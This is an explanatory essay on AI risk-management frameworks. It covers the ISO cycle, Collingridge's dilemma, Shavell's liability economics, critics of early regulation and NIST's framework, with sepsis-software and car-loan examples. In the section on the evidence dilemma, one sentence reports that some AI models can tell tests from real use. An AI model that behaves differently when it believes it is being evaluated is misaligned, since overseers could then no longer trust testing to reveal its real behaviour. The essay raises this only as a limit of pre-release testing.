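# Managing the risks of AI before harm appears: how risk-management frameworks work and whether they change outcomes

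## What is a risk-management framework for AI?

A risk-management framework for AI is a repeatable procedure an organisation uses to look for the ways an AI system could cause harm, measure and reduce those risks, and monitor the system once people use it, with named people responsible for the work. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have all published such frameworks since 2023. Some are for developers (organisations that build AI systems), some for deployers (organisations that put them to use), and many for both.

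A hospital might buy software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software monitors each patient's pulse, temperature and blood tests, and alerts a nurse when the pattern looks dangerous. The company that made the software is the developer, and the hospital is the deployer.

Before launch, the hospital works out who could be harmed and how. The developer may have trained the software on much younger patients than the hospital usually treats, or the software may raise so many false alarms that nurses stop responding. So staff run it silently for two months, compare its alerts with what happened to the patients, and decide how many missed cases would be too many. Then they switch it on in a single ward, overseen by a doctor who has the authority to switch it off. Six months later the laboratory replaces a blood analyser, the readings shift slightly, and the software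 starts to miss cases it used to catch. No test before launch could have found this fault, because it did not exist yet. A monthly comparison of alerts with diagnoses will find it, but without that check the hospital may learn of it from a death or a lawsuit.

### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. India has adopted ISO's list of terms as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO 31073:2022* (2022). A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as hospital software that fails to flag a patient with sepsis on a ward where nurses have come to rely on it. The harm is the injury the patient suffers from getting antibiotics too late. Risk combines how likely that harm is with how severe it would be.

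*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that AI researchers often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. The distinction matters because the same hazard can carry very different risks in different places. For example, patient-monitoring software that fails to raise an alarm is far more dangerous on a night ward with one nurse for thirty beds than in an intensive care unit where someone is always watching.

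*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) draws on a 1981 scheme by Kaplan and Garrick, who described a risk by a scenario, its likelihood, and its consequences. The simplest way to combine likelihood and consequences into a single number is to multiply them, but very different risks can have the same product. One certain death and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths both come to one expected death, yet few people would manage them in the same way.

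Suppose that each year 20 patients would be treated late because the software gave no alert and nobody noticed they needed treatment, and that a quarter of them, five people, would suffer lasting organ damage. As a safeguard, the hospital has nurses examine every patient every four hours, whether or not there is an alert. Late treatments fall from 20 to eight a year, and serious injuries from five to two. Those two injuries are the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place. Risk tolerance is the amount of residual risk the hospital has decided to accept. If it decided beforehand to accept no more than one serious injury a year, the software is not ready, and the hospital must add another safeguard, limit how the software is used, or abandon it.

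The estimate of two injuries a year covers only known risks and assumes the safeguards work as intended, so it may understate the hospital's residual risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that safeguards (ISO's term is "controls") do not always have the effect their designers intended, and that residual risk can include risks nobody has identified.

The sum also leaves out the benefit. If the software catches thirty cases that staff would have missed, that benefit may outweigh two injuries. According to *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025), ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, allows a maker to weigh benefit against residual risk when that risk is still unacceptable and further safeguards are not practicable.

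Sources disagree about who should set the tolerance. In ISO's vocabulary, it belongs to the organisation or any other party with an interest in the outcome. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) instead treats it as the level of risk that society will accept from AI, which regulators should in principle set through a democratic process. If regulators don't set it, the paper argues, developers should at least write down their own tolerance, because otherwise they set it implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and outsiders cannot tell what it is.

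"Risk" also has a second, broader meaning. ISO's general standards define it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own. Safety engineers mean only the likelihood and severity of harm, and the European Union's AI Act uses the word in the same way. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that the Act is about people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while ISO focuses on organisational goals. A hospital could follow the ISO definition and still rank damage to its reputation above injury to a patient. It could also "treat" a risk by buying insurance, which protects its budget but not its patients. For that reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "mitigation" and excludes measures that only transfer or accept a risk. The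 safety engineers' meaning is the useful one for managing harm to patients or the public.

### The risk-management cycle

Most AI frameworks follow a cycle that is much older than current AI systems. The best-known description of it is ISO 31000, a guideline for any organisation and any kind of risk. The current edition is ISO (2018). For the hospital, the cycle works as follows.

1. Set the context. The hospital decides which wards, patients and uses the work covers, and writes down the criteria by which it will judge a risk acceptable.
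2. Identify. Staff look for hazards, the events that could follow and their consequences, using past records, expert opinion and the worries of nurses and patients.
3. Analyse. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. Evaluate. They compare those estimates with the criteria from the first step.
5. Treat. They add safeguards, change the use or abandon it.
6. Monitor and review. They check continually whether performance has drifted from what they expected, and ask at intervals whether the safeguards still work. What they find sends them back to whichever earlier step needs redoing.

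Consultation and record-keeping continue throughout. The order of the first and fourth steps matters because a hospital that sets its criteria after seeing the miss rate will be tempted to choose criteria that the miss rate meets. The fifth step can create new risks. For example, checks every four hours take nurses' time away from other patients.

Steps two to four make up a risk assessment, which people often confuse with risk management as a whole. A company that commissions an assessment before launch and then files it away has completed only those steps and has not acted on the risks identified.

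AI makes this cycle harder to carry out. In their joint guidance on AI risk, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), another technical standards body, write that risk management has to be "dynamic" because AI systems change through continued learning and refinement, and because customers' expectations and the law change quickly (ISO/IEC, 2023). Ziosi and colleagues add that existing AI standards mainly suit narrow systems, which are built for one task, like the sepsis alarm. A general-purpose chatbot on the same ward might both summarise notes and answer questions about drug doses, and the hospital would have to anticipate uses that neither it nor the developer intended. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

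### How this differs from bans, approval and liability

Risk management is one of several ways to deal with a dangerous product. A ban forbids a use no matter how carefully anyone manages it, and the AI Act contains several bans. Under approval before sale, an outside authority examines the product and decides whether it can be sold, as medicines regulators do. Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards, so it influences behaviour beforehand only to the extent that firms expect to be caught and held liable.

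In anticipatory risk management, the organisation does the work itself throughout the life of the system, starting well before release and continuing after it. This work is sometimes described as happening "alongside deployment", which can wrongly suggest that it starts at release. The hospital's silent trial and its monthly comparisons are parts of the same process, and the comparisons can overturn the trial's conclusions.

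These approaches can all apply to the same system. The sepsis software might need a regulator's approval as a medical device, the hospital might also run its own risk management, and an injured patient could still sue.

### Who issues the frameworks, and what force they have

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released the best-known framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. It is voluntary, and organisations can adapt it. ISO/IEC 23894 is also voluntary guidance. It follows the clauses of ISO 31000 and adds advice specific to AI. ISO 31000 is only guidance too, and ISO states that it cannot be used for certification.

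ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, differs in that organisations can be certified as meeting it. Leading AI developers also write their own policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, for severe risks from their most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Article 9 of the EU AI Act makes risk management a legal duty for systems the Act classes as high-risk, but the duty has not yet taken effect. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

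Buyers are likely to misread the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard covers an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, roles and processes for AI. The organisation sets the system's scope and chooses which of the standard's 38 listed controls to apply, but it must justify the controls it includes and leaves out. ISO/IEC (2023) define "effectiveness" as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so effectiveness is measured largely against the organisation's own plan. An accredited outside body audits the system. Certificates usually last three years, with an audit every year. ISO (2025) has since published separate requirements for the auditors.

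AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four named services, and passed its first yearly audit in November 2025 with no findings. This is decent evidence that the company runs a working process for those four services, but it is no evidence about its other products. The certificate also doesn't show that any of the four is safe for a particular hospital's patients, or that a system meets the AI Act, which regulates individual systems and their uses rather than the quality of a firm's management.

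### Making firms manage their own risks

Article 9 is a form of management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan for and manage their own risks but does not prescribe the method or the result. Coglianese and Lazer (2001) named and described this kind of law in *Management-Based Regulation*, before it was applied to AI. In a later article with the same main title, they contrast it with two more traditional kinds of rule. A technology-based rule would tell the hospital which software or safeguard to install. A performance-based rule would set a maximum rate of missed cases and leave the rest to the hospital. A management-based rule would require the hospital to study how cases get missed, write a plan, act on it and show an inspector the records. Coglianese and Lazer's own examples come from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

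Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the government under such a law as a "meta-regulator", which directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge whether they do so adequately.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend this approach for AI. They consider fixed regulatory barriers, or "guardrails", unrealistic for a technology with so many forms and uses, and prefer "leashes", which allow movement under someone's control. The approach is attractive because a firm usually knows its system better than any official does. But relying on that knowledge means giving the firm discretion that the regulator would otherwise have, and a firm that wants to launch has a strong incentive to find its own risks acceptable.

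### Adoption, compliance and outcome

Whether such a framework "works" is three questions, and evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on another. The first is whether the organisation adopted a framework, which a published policy or a certificate can settle. The second is whether it followed the framework. Answering that requires records showing whether somebody at the hospital made the monthly comparison, and whether the doctor in charge had the software changed when the numbers turned bad. Producing every required document without changing any decisions is called paper compliance.

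Even perfect compliance with a framework does not guarantee that harm will fall, because the safeguards may be the wrong ones. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the framework, such as a hospital hiring more nurses. Comparing incident counts from before and after does not always settle the question, because a hospital that starts looking for missed cases finds more of them, so the recorded number can rise in the same year that care improves.

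## Why manage risks before harm appears instead of waiting for it?

One argument for managing risks before harm appears is that by the time a harm is clear, the system that causes it may be very expensive to change. Another is that a firm that expects never to pay for a harm has little reason to prevent it. Waiting does have advantages, since an organisation that waits knows what went wrong and spends nothing on preventing harms that would never have happened.

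### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but know too little about what it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

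*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 designers could have changed the car easily, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Now that these effects are clear, changing the car means also changing the many other technologies that depend on it.

Something similar could happen with the hospital's sepsis software. In the first month the hospital can switch it off and lose almost nothing. Five years later it may have cut the night shift, hired nurses who have never looked for sepsis without an alert, and tied the software into its patient records. If a serious fault comes to light then, it will be dangerous either to keep using the software or to switch it off.

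Collingridge recommended making decisions "corrigible" rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve this problem. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and easily and undo it without much loss. Genus and Stirling list related strategies from his work, such as keeping several technical options available and preferring many small units to a few large ones. The hospital could start with one ward, sign a one-year contract and have its nurses keep practising without the alerts.

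Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that someone who cannot predict a technology's effects cannot tell how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution from cars. If ignorance were total, there would be no reason to prefer one path over another. Croy answers that ignorance is rarely total. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. The hospital is in a similar position, because it already knows that alarms fail, that staff come to rely on them and that laboratories replace equipment. The case for acting early therefore depends on knowing something about the danger, though much less than a court would require as proof.

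*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with several decades of experience, mainly with environmental and safety risks, and finds that its strongest form is wrong. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel, and chemists know what that gives off. Nuclear power and civil aviation can fail in ways that are hard to predict, but engineers built in several layers of protection, and competent organisations run a fairly small number of standardised plants and aircraft types.

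The article places AI among the harder cases, which are technologies so broad and loosely defined that their risks depend on how people use them. That description fits a general-purpose chatbot better than the sepsis software, whose main failure any nurse could predict. It also fits the use of AI better than the development of the most capable models, which a few companies control.

### The evidence dilemma

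Bengio and colleagues call the AI policy version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Collingridge worried mostly about technologies becoming entrenched, and Bengio and colleagues add that safeguards can too. For example, if a regulator requires every sepsis product to pass a test on the same 10,000 old patient records, suppliers will design for that test and auditors will learn to check it. Firms that have passed will have a reason to defend the test, even when the records no longer resemble current patients. An early rule should therefore be as easy to correct as the technology it covers.

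Waiting can also bias decisions towards taking too much risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters's argument that when nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate and the fleet takes too many fish. AI developers and their customers have a similar interest in treating thin evidence as reassuring. Testing before release helps, but it cannot settle how risky a model is, partly because some models can now distinguish tests from real use.

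### The value of keeping options open

Some harms cannot be undone, and economists have explained why this matters even to someone with no particular dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered choices such as whether to build on wild land. A developer who builds now cannot restore the land if people later turn out to value it highly. Waiting keeps both choices open, which gives it an extra value that economists call quasi-option value. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

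Suppose the hospital could save money by dismissing its experienced night team and relying on the software, but could never rebuild the team. The hospital gains $10 million over the years if the software is good and loses $8 million if it is bad. With even odds, committing now is worth $1 million on average, so by a simple calculation, the hospital should do it.

Now suppose a one-year trial would show whether the software is good, but the delay would cost the hospital $1 million in savings if it is. The hospital would then dismiss the team only if the trial showed that the software was good. It would have an even chance of gaining $9 million or nothing, an average of $4.5 million. That is $3.5 million more than the average gain from committing now.

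This result holds only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse, and there is a chance to learn more before making it. If the hospital could rehire the team the next day, it would lose little by going ahead at once. If it would learn nothing from the trial, the delay would only cost money. For AI developers, publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is an especially clear example of an irreversible decision, because a developer cannot recall the weights once other people have copied them.

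Option value can also count against precautions. The OECD points out that policy costs may be irreversible as well. A government that could not easily dismantle a large licensing agency has a reason to learn more before building one.

People also learn little by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late (2026)*, a model of how businesses adopt AI, compares immediate deployment, waiting and a limited pilot. A firm that waits stays flexible but gains no experience of its own. A pilot costs money, but it gives the firm that experience and leaves the main decision open. Although the model is about profit, the same reasoning supports the hospital's silent trial.

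*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator and a firm that are both uncertain about a new technology. It favours arrangements that leave the firm responsive to bad news and set a hard limit on how much it can use the technology. Without the limit, a firm that stays mildly optimistic can cause unbounded losses in the worst case.

### Why the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough

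None of this explains why firms need outside pressure. A firm that expects to pay for any harm it causes already has a reason to prevent it, and can choose the cheapest way to do so. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when this incentive is enough.

In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a firm can spend an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society does best when the firm minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

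$$x + p(x)\,h$$

A firm that faces only the threat of a lawsuit minimises something else. If *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident and *y* is everything the firm owns, its expected cost is:

$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h, y)$$

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets, because a court cannot collect money the firm does not have. The two expressions are equal only if a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full.

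Suppose a firm can spend $1 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. The safeguard would prevent $4 million of expected harm, a net gain to society of $3 million. But the firm has only $10 million in assets and a 50% chance of being sued if the harm occurs, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only $0.2 million (4% × 50% × $10 million). A firm that cares only about money will not buy it.

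Even if a lawsuit were certain, the saving would rise only to $0.4 million. The safeguard is worth its cost to the firm only if the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by the amount the firm could lose exceeds $25 million. A firm certain to be sued would need more than $25 million in assets, and one with a 50% chance of being sued would need more than $50 million.

Courts can correct for a low chance of suit by raising damages. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the multiplier as 1/*q*, where *q* is the fraction of the time that injurers pay. This works for firms that can pay the higher damages. A large company with a 20% chance of a lawsuit would save only $0.8 million from the same safeguard and would skip it. If courts awarded five times the harm, the saving would rise to $4 million. The firm with $10 million would ignore the higher damages because it could not pay them.

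Regulation avoids this problem by requiring the safeguard regardless of the firm's assets, but a regulator usually knows less about each firm than the firm does. If half of all firms could cause a $100 million harm and the other half only a $10 million harm, the same safeguard would prevent $4 million of expected harm at each more dangerous firm and $0.4 million at each safer one. A regulator that cannot tell them apart should require the safeguard at every firm, because its average benefit of $2.2 million exceeds its $1 million cost. But each safer firm would then spend $0.6 million more on the safeguard than it prevents in expected harm.

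Shavell finds that combining regulation and liability is usually best. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would be without lawsuits, and the threat of liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. If firms are too poor to pay damages or too unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to rely on the standard alone.

### Liability or regulation for AI?

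*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* lists four factors that decide between liability after harm and regulation before it: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer can escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run (Shavell 1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984).

Liability leaves decisions about risk to the firm, which is an advantage when the firm knows the most. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an "enormous asymmetry" in technical expertise between the leading developers and everyone else, including regulators and academic experts. But developers don't yet understand some of the most serious risks, and Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages them from investigating those risks and disclosing what they find. A regulator may also know things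 that no single firm does, for example if it collects reports of failures from hundreds of hospitals.

Whether AI firms could pay for harm depends on the firm and the size of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines which developers could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Trout works for an AI insurer, although the company did not fund the research. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed more money from investors. Inability to pay is therefore a strong reason to act in advance against a catastrophe, but a weak reason to do so against a single injury to a patient who could sue a giant company.

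Trout concluded that the race for market share, overconfident founders, and rivals benefiting from safety research they did not fund are bigger problems than developers' inability to pay claims. Trout had expected inability to pay to be the main problem, but now doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. If Trout is right, even a developer that can pay every claim may take too little care. A developer close to bankruptcy may take even less. Ramakrishnan warns that a firm facing a ruinous judgment could gamble on riskier projects in the hope of earning enough to survive.

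To make liability work better, an article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making the leading developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment (2026)*, which models a provider whose AI other companies build on, finds that making the provider liable can raise or lower total safety spending. Liability gives the provider a reason to invest in safety, but it also reduces the profits that pay for such investment, and the provider may pass the cost on in higher fees.

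AI firms can also escape lawsuits fairly easily, which strengthens the case for regulation. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* says that software makers disclaim liability in their contracts, and that lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care for a developer. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, so even a victim with a good case may not find an expert to testify. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law (2026)* describes proposals to presume that an AI system was defective unless its developer or deployer shows otherwise. If legislatures adopt such rules, this argument for regulation will weaken.

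Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only when someone brings a claim, while inspectors must be paid every year. Lawsuits are expensive, though. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. For AI, the comparison depends heavily on whom the regulator would inspect. Inspecting a handful of leading developers would be fairly cheap, but inspecting every hospital, bank and school that uses AI would cost a great deal.

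These considerations lead to different answers for different uses of AI. A large hospital has money and insurance, and its patients know where they were treated, so the threat of a lawsuit probably does a lot of good there. The same threat does very little to restrain a small developer whose model could contribute to a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan defends the ordinary law of negligence as the best basis for AI lawsuits, but still concludes that regulation in advance is urgently necessary. A Lawfare article gives lawsuits a "subsidiary" role and favors regulation if only one of the two is possible.

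### The case against acting early

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for the opposite approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. He argued that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, so they waste much of what they spend on anticipation. Trial and error also produces knowledge and wealth, which protect people against dangers that nobody predicted. For example, a long assessment of a hospital's sepsis software prepares it for one danger at most, while spending the same money on spare nurses would help it cope with faulty software, a new virus or a power cut.

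This is a good argument against trying to predict everything, but many of the practices in a risk-management framework build resilience in Wildavsky's sense. The hospital's monthly comparisons catch faults that nobody predicted, provided somebody set up the comparisons beforehand. Resilience also works only if people survive the first error and can learn from it. A hospital can learn from one missed case of sepsis, terrible as it is for the patient, but it is much less clear that the world could recover from an engineered pandemic and learn from it.

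Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people understand a danger well and have a safe remedy. But some of the worst AI harms that developers worry about are poorly understood and might also be impossible to recover from, so neither anticipating them nor waiting for them is a comfortable choice. People who accept most of the same facts disagree most about how to handle these harms.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized the precautionary principle. The mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. Sunstein objected that precautions create risks of their own, so a strong version, applied consistently, forbids every choice, including doing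 nothing.

A country that rejects nuclear reactors out of caution and burns coal instead may kill more people than it saves. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at about 4,000, and the deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States at 13,200 in 2010 alone. The hospital faces the same trade-off on a small scale. If its software would catch thirty cases a year that staff miss, a two-month silent trial leaves about five patients without an alert that could have helped them.

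The hospital should count those five patients among the trial's harms, and perhaps shorten the trial for that reason. Sunstein's argument defeats any rule based only on the risks of acting, but not a procedure that also weighs the risks of holding back. He also supported special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that courts, existing laws and social adaptation can deal with most problems afterwards. In his view, designing policy around worst cases prevents the best outcomes, and this loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees the products that firms never built.

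The unseen loss is real, but Thierer relies heavily on remedies after the fact, which are weakest in cases like the $10 million firm. Some opponents of AI regulation object to these remedies too. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) replies to Kevin Frazier, who argued that state liability rules would stifle innovation and that it was too early to rely on existing tort law. Anyone who rejects both regulation and liability must rely on market pressure and a firm's good intentions. Market pressure can work when customers understand a product's risks, but it does little for people who never chose the product.

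Rules set in advance can also help innovators. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes, which makes lawsuits unpredictable and deters firms from useful activities. Clear safety standards can encourage those activities, especially if firms that meet them are protected from lawsuits. Risk-management frameworks also don't normally require firms to get permission before they launch a product. Thierer's objection is strongest on cost, because a $200,000 assessment is trivial for Google but could put a start-up with five employees out of business.

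Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, update the resilience argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to rebuild their work around a new tool. That leaves time to notice and fix problems. They oppose drastic steps such as restricting powerful models to a few companies, because that would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if the restrictions failed.

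Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will spread slowly, but doesn't refute it, because using a chatbot every week is very different from letting AI run a hospital ward. Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice also overlaps with risk management more than their paper's title suggests. They want governments to track AI failures and gather better evidence, and both are easier to start before a system is widely used.

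A related criticism is that safety work focuses on the wrong place, because making one component safer may not make people safer. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute agrees with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier criticisms of controls on AI models. It compares such controls to the rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina, when the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences, although weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. It recommends that organisations start from the harm they hope to prevent and look at the whole setting, which for the hospital means the nurses, the staffing levels and the analyser as well as the software. It does not recommend waiting for harm to appear.

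### How far the argument goes

Despite these objections, there is a good case for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as the hospital's trial on a single ward or keeping a manual alternative. Neither requires an accurate forecast, and if the software turns out to be harmless, the hospital has lost little. Expensive or permanent measures need more evidence that the danger is real, unless the possible harm is very large and irreversible.

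This conclusion doesn't make the case for any particular framework. Someone could accept it and still prefer compulsory insurance, stricter liability or the flexible "leashes" that Coglianese and Crum recommend. Shavell's argument also supports legal duties much better than voluntary advice. Under a voluntary framework, the $10 million firm still saves only $0.2 million by spending $1 million. Voluntary advice is more useful to a firm that already has a reason to prevent harm but doesn't know how.

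Only evidence on outcomes can show whether a given procedure reduces harm, however good the reasons for acting early. Governments have tried to anticipate harm before, through formal assessments of new technologies and of the environmental impact of projects. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, those assessments rarely guided decisions about risk as their designers had hoped, and some became little more than a formality.

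## How does the NIST framework work?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework consists mainly of 72 short statements about what an organisation that manages AI risk well will have done. One of them is that the organisation has decided and written down how much risk it will accept. Organisations choose how to make each statement true and can skip any that don't apply to them.

### Origin

Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, specifying that it be voluntary and not require specific solutions. NIST asked for written comments, held three workshops, and published a concept paper and two drafts before it released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. In July 2024 it added the Generative AI Profile, a version for systems that produce text, images and other content.

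In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that had promoted the framework, but the framework stayed in place as voluntary guidance. According to Dhiman, federal agencies and buyers increasingly expect suppliers to meet it as a baseline.

### The four functions

NIST calls the 72 statements subcategories. It groups them into 19 categories, and the categories into four "functions".

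| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Main task | Typical products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Set policy and make named people responsible | Policies, a list of AI systems, a record of who can stop each one |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Describe the system, its use and whom it could harm | A description of the use, a list of possible harms, a risk tolerance |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Test the system and track its risks | Test results, monitoring data, a note of what nobody could measure |
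| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decide what to do about the risks, and do it | A launch decision, a monitoring plan, a procedure for suspension |

Map, Measure and Manage involve much the same work as the six-step ISO cycle. Govern applies to the organisation as a whole, while the other three apply to each AI system separately. NIST expects most users to set up Govern and then start with Map, but it says the framework is not a checklist or a fixed sequence of steps.

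A hypothetical lender receives 20,000 car loan applications a month and wants an AI assistant to decide on them. The assistant would approve about 14,000 and refuse about 6,000, and employees would check the refusals before any letters went out.

### Govern: deciding who is responsible

Senior managers do most of the work under the Govern function, with help from lawyers and compliance staff. They find out which laws apply, write the organisation's policies on AI, list the AI systems it uses, train staff and plan for problems with suppliers.

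For the lender, the laws include the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination and requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. If the lender is a national bank, it must also satisfy examiners from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Their framework for judging banks' use of AI covers credit decisions, human checks and performance monitoring (OCC, 2026).

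Under subcategory Govern 2.3, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks". The lender's board therefore makes the head of lending responsible for the assistant's results. The board gives the power to suspend the assistant to the head of risk, whose bonus doesn't depend on how many loans the company makes. Otherwise, only the head of lending could suspend it, and they would lose money by doing so.

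The lender rents the underlying model from an AI company, which may update it at short notice. Govern 6.2 calls for a plan in case a supplier's high-risk system fails, so the lender keeps enough trained loan officers to take over. Govern 1.7 calls for procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely", because withdrawing a system can also do harm, for example if 3,000 people are waiting for an answer when the lender turns the assistant off.

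Organizations can fairly easily comply with Govern on paper. Its first category is that policies and practices should be "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025) matches NIST's statements to a catalogue of security measures. It links this category to a measure for publishing documentation but marks the two as only partly overlapping, which is sensible because an organization can publish a policy without implementing it.

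### Map: working out who could be harmed

Under Map, an organisation describes what the system is for, where people will use it, what it cannot do, and what harm its mistakes would cause. This requires people with different kinds of knowledge. At the lender, an engineer knows that the assistant struggles with blurred scans, a loan officer knows that seasonal workers have payslips that look irregular, and an adviser from a debt charity knows what happens to people who cannot replace a broken car.

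The group lists two main harms. The assistant could refuse people who qualify for a loan, and some of them would then borrow at a much higher rate elsewhere or lose a job they can only reach by car. It could also approve people who cannot afford the repayments. Loosening the assistant's approval criteria could reduce wrongful refusals, but more of the approved loans would then end in default. The rest of the example focuses on wrongful refusals.

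Map 1.5 reads: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The lender finds from its past decisions that its loan officers, working without AI, wrongly refuse about 35 people a month. It decides to allow up to 40 wrongful refusals a month with the assistant, because applicants would get an answer in minutes instead of three days. Someone else might choose a different limit, but the lender gave a reason for this one and chose it before anyone had tested the assistant.

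Map 3.5 covers human oversight, which the organisation has to define, assess and document. The lender writes that a trained checker will spend about ten minutes on each refusal, will see the original documents, and can reverse the decision without asking a manager. An entry that said only "A human reviews all refusals" would be too vague.

By the end of Map, an organisation should know enough to make an early decision about whether to continue. If the debt adviser had shown that wrongful refusals often cause people to lose their homes, the lender might have dropped the project at that stage, or used the assistant only for approvals.

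### Measure: testing the assistant and the people who check it

Measure is the largest and most technical function. Testers choose methods, run them before launch, and repeat them while the system is in use. Outside assessors or employees who did not build the system should take part (Measure 1.3). The organisation should also record any risks it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1), so that readers don't mistake a missing measurement for a lack of risk.

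The lender runs the assistant on 20,000 old applications, and it refuses 6,000. Senior underwriters, who judge difficult applications, review all the refusals and find 100 people whom the lender's own rules would have accepted, so the assistant wrongly refused 0.5% of applicants. In a trial of the human check, checkers who don't know which refusals are wrong catch 70 of the 100.

The remaining wrongful refusals, *R*, depend on the number of applications *N*, the assistant's error rate *e* and the share of errors the checkers catch, *c*:

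$$R = N \times e \times (1 - c) = 20{,}000 \times 0.005 \times (1 - 0.7) = 30$$

Those 30 people a month are the residual risk, and the tolerance is 40. Measure 2.6 calls for a demonstration that "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and the assistant passes on this measure.

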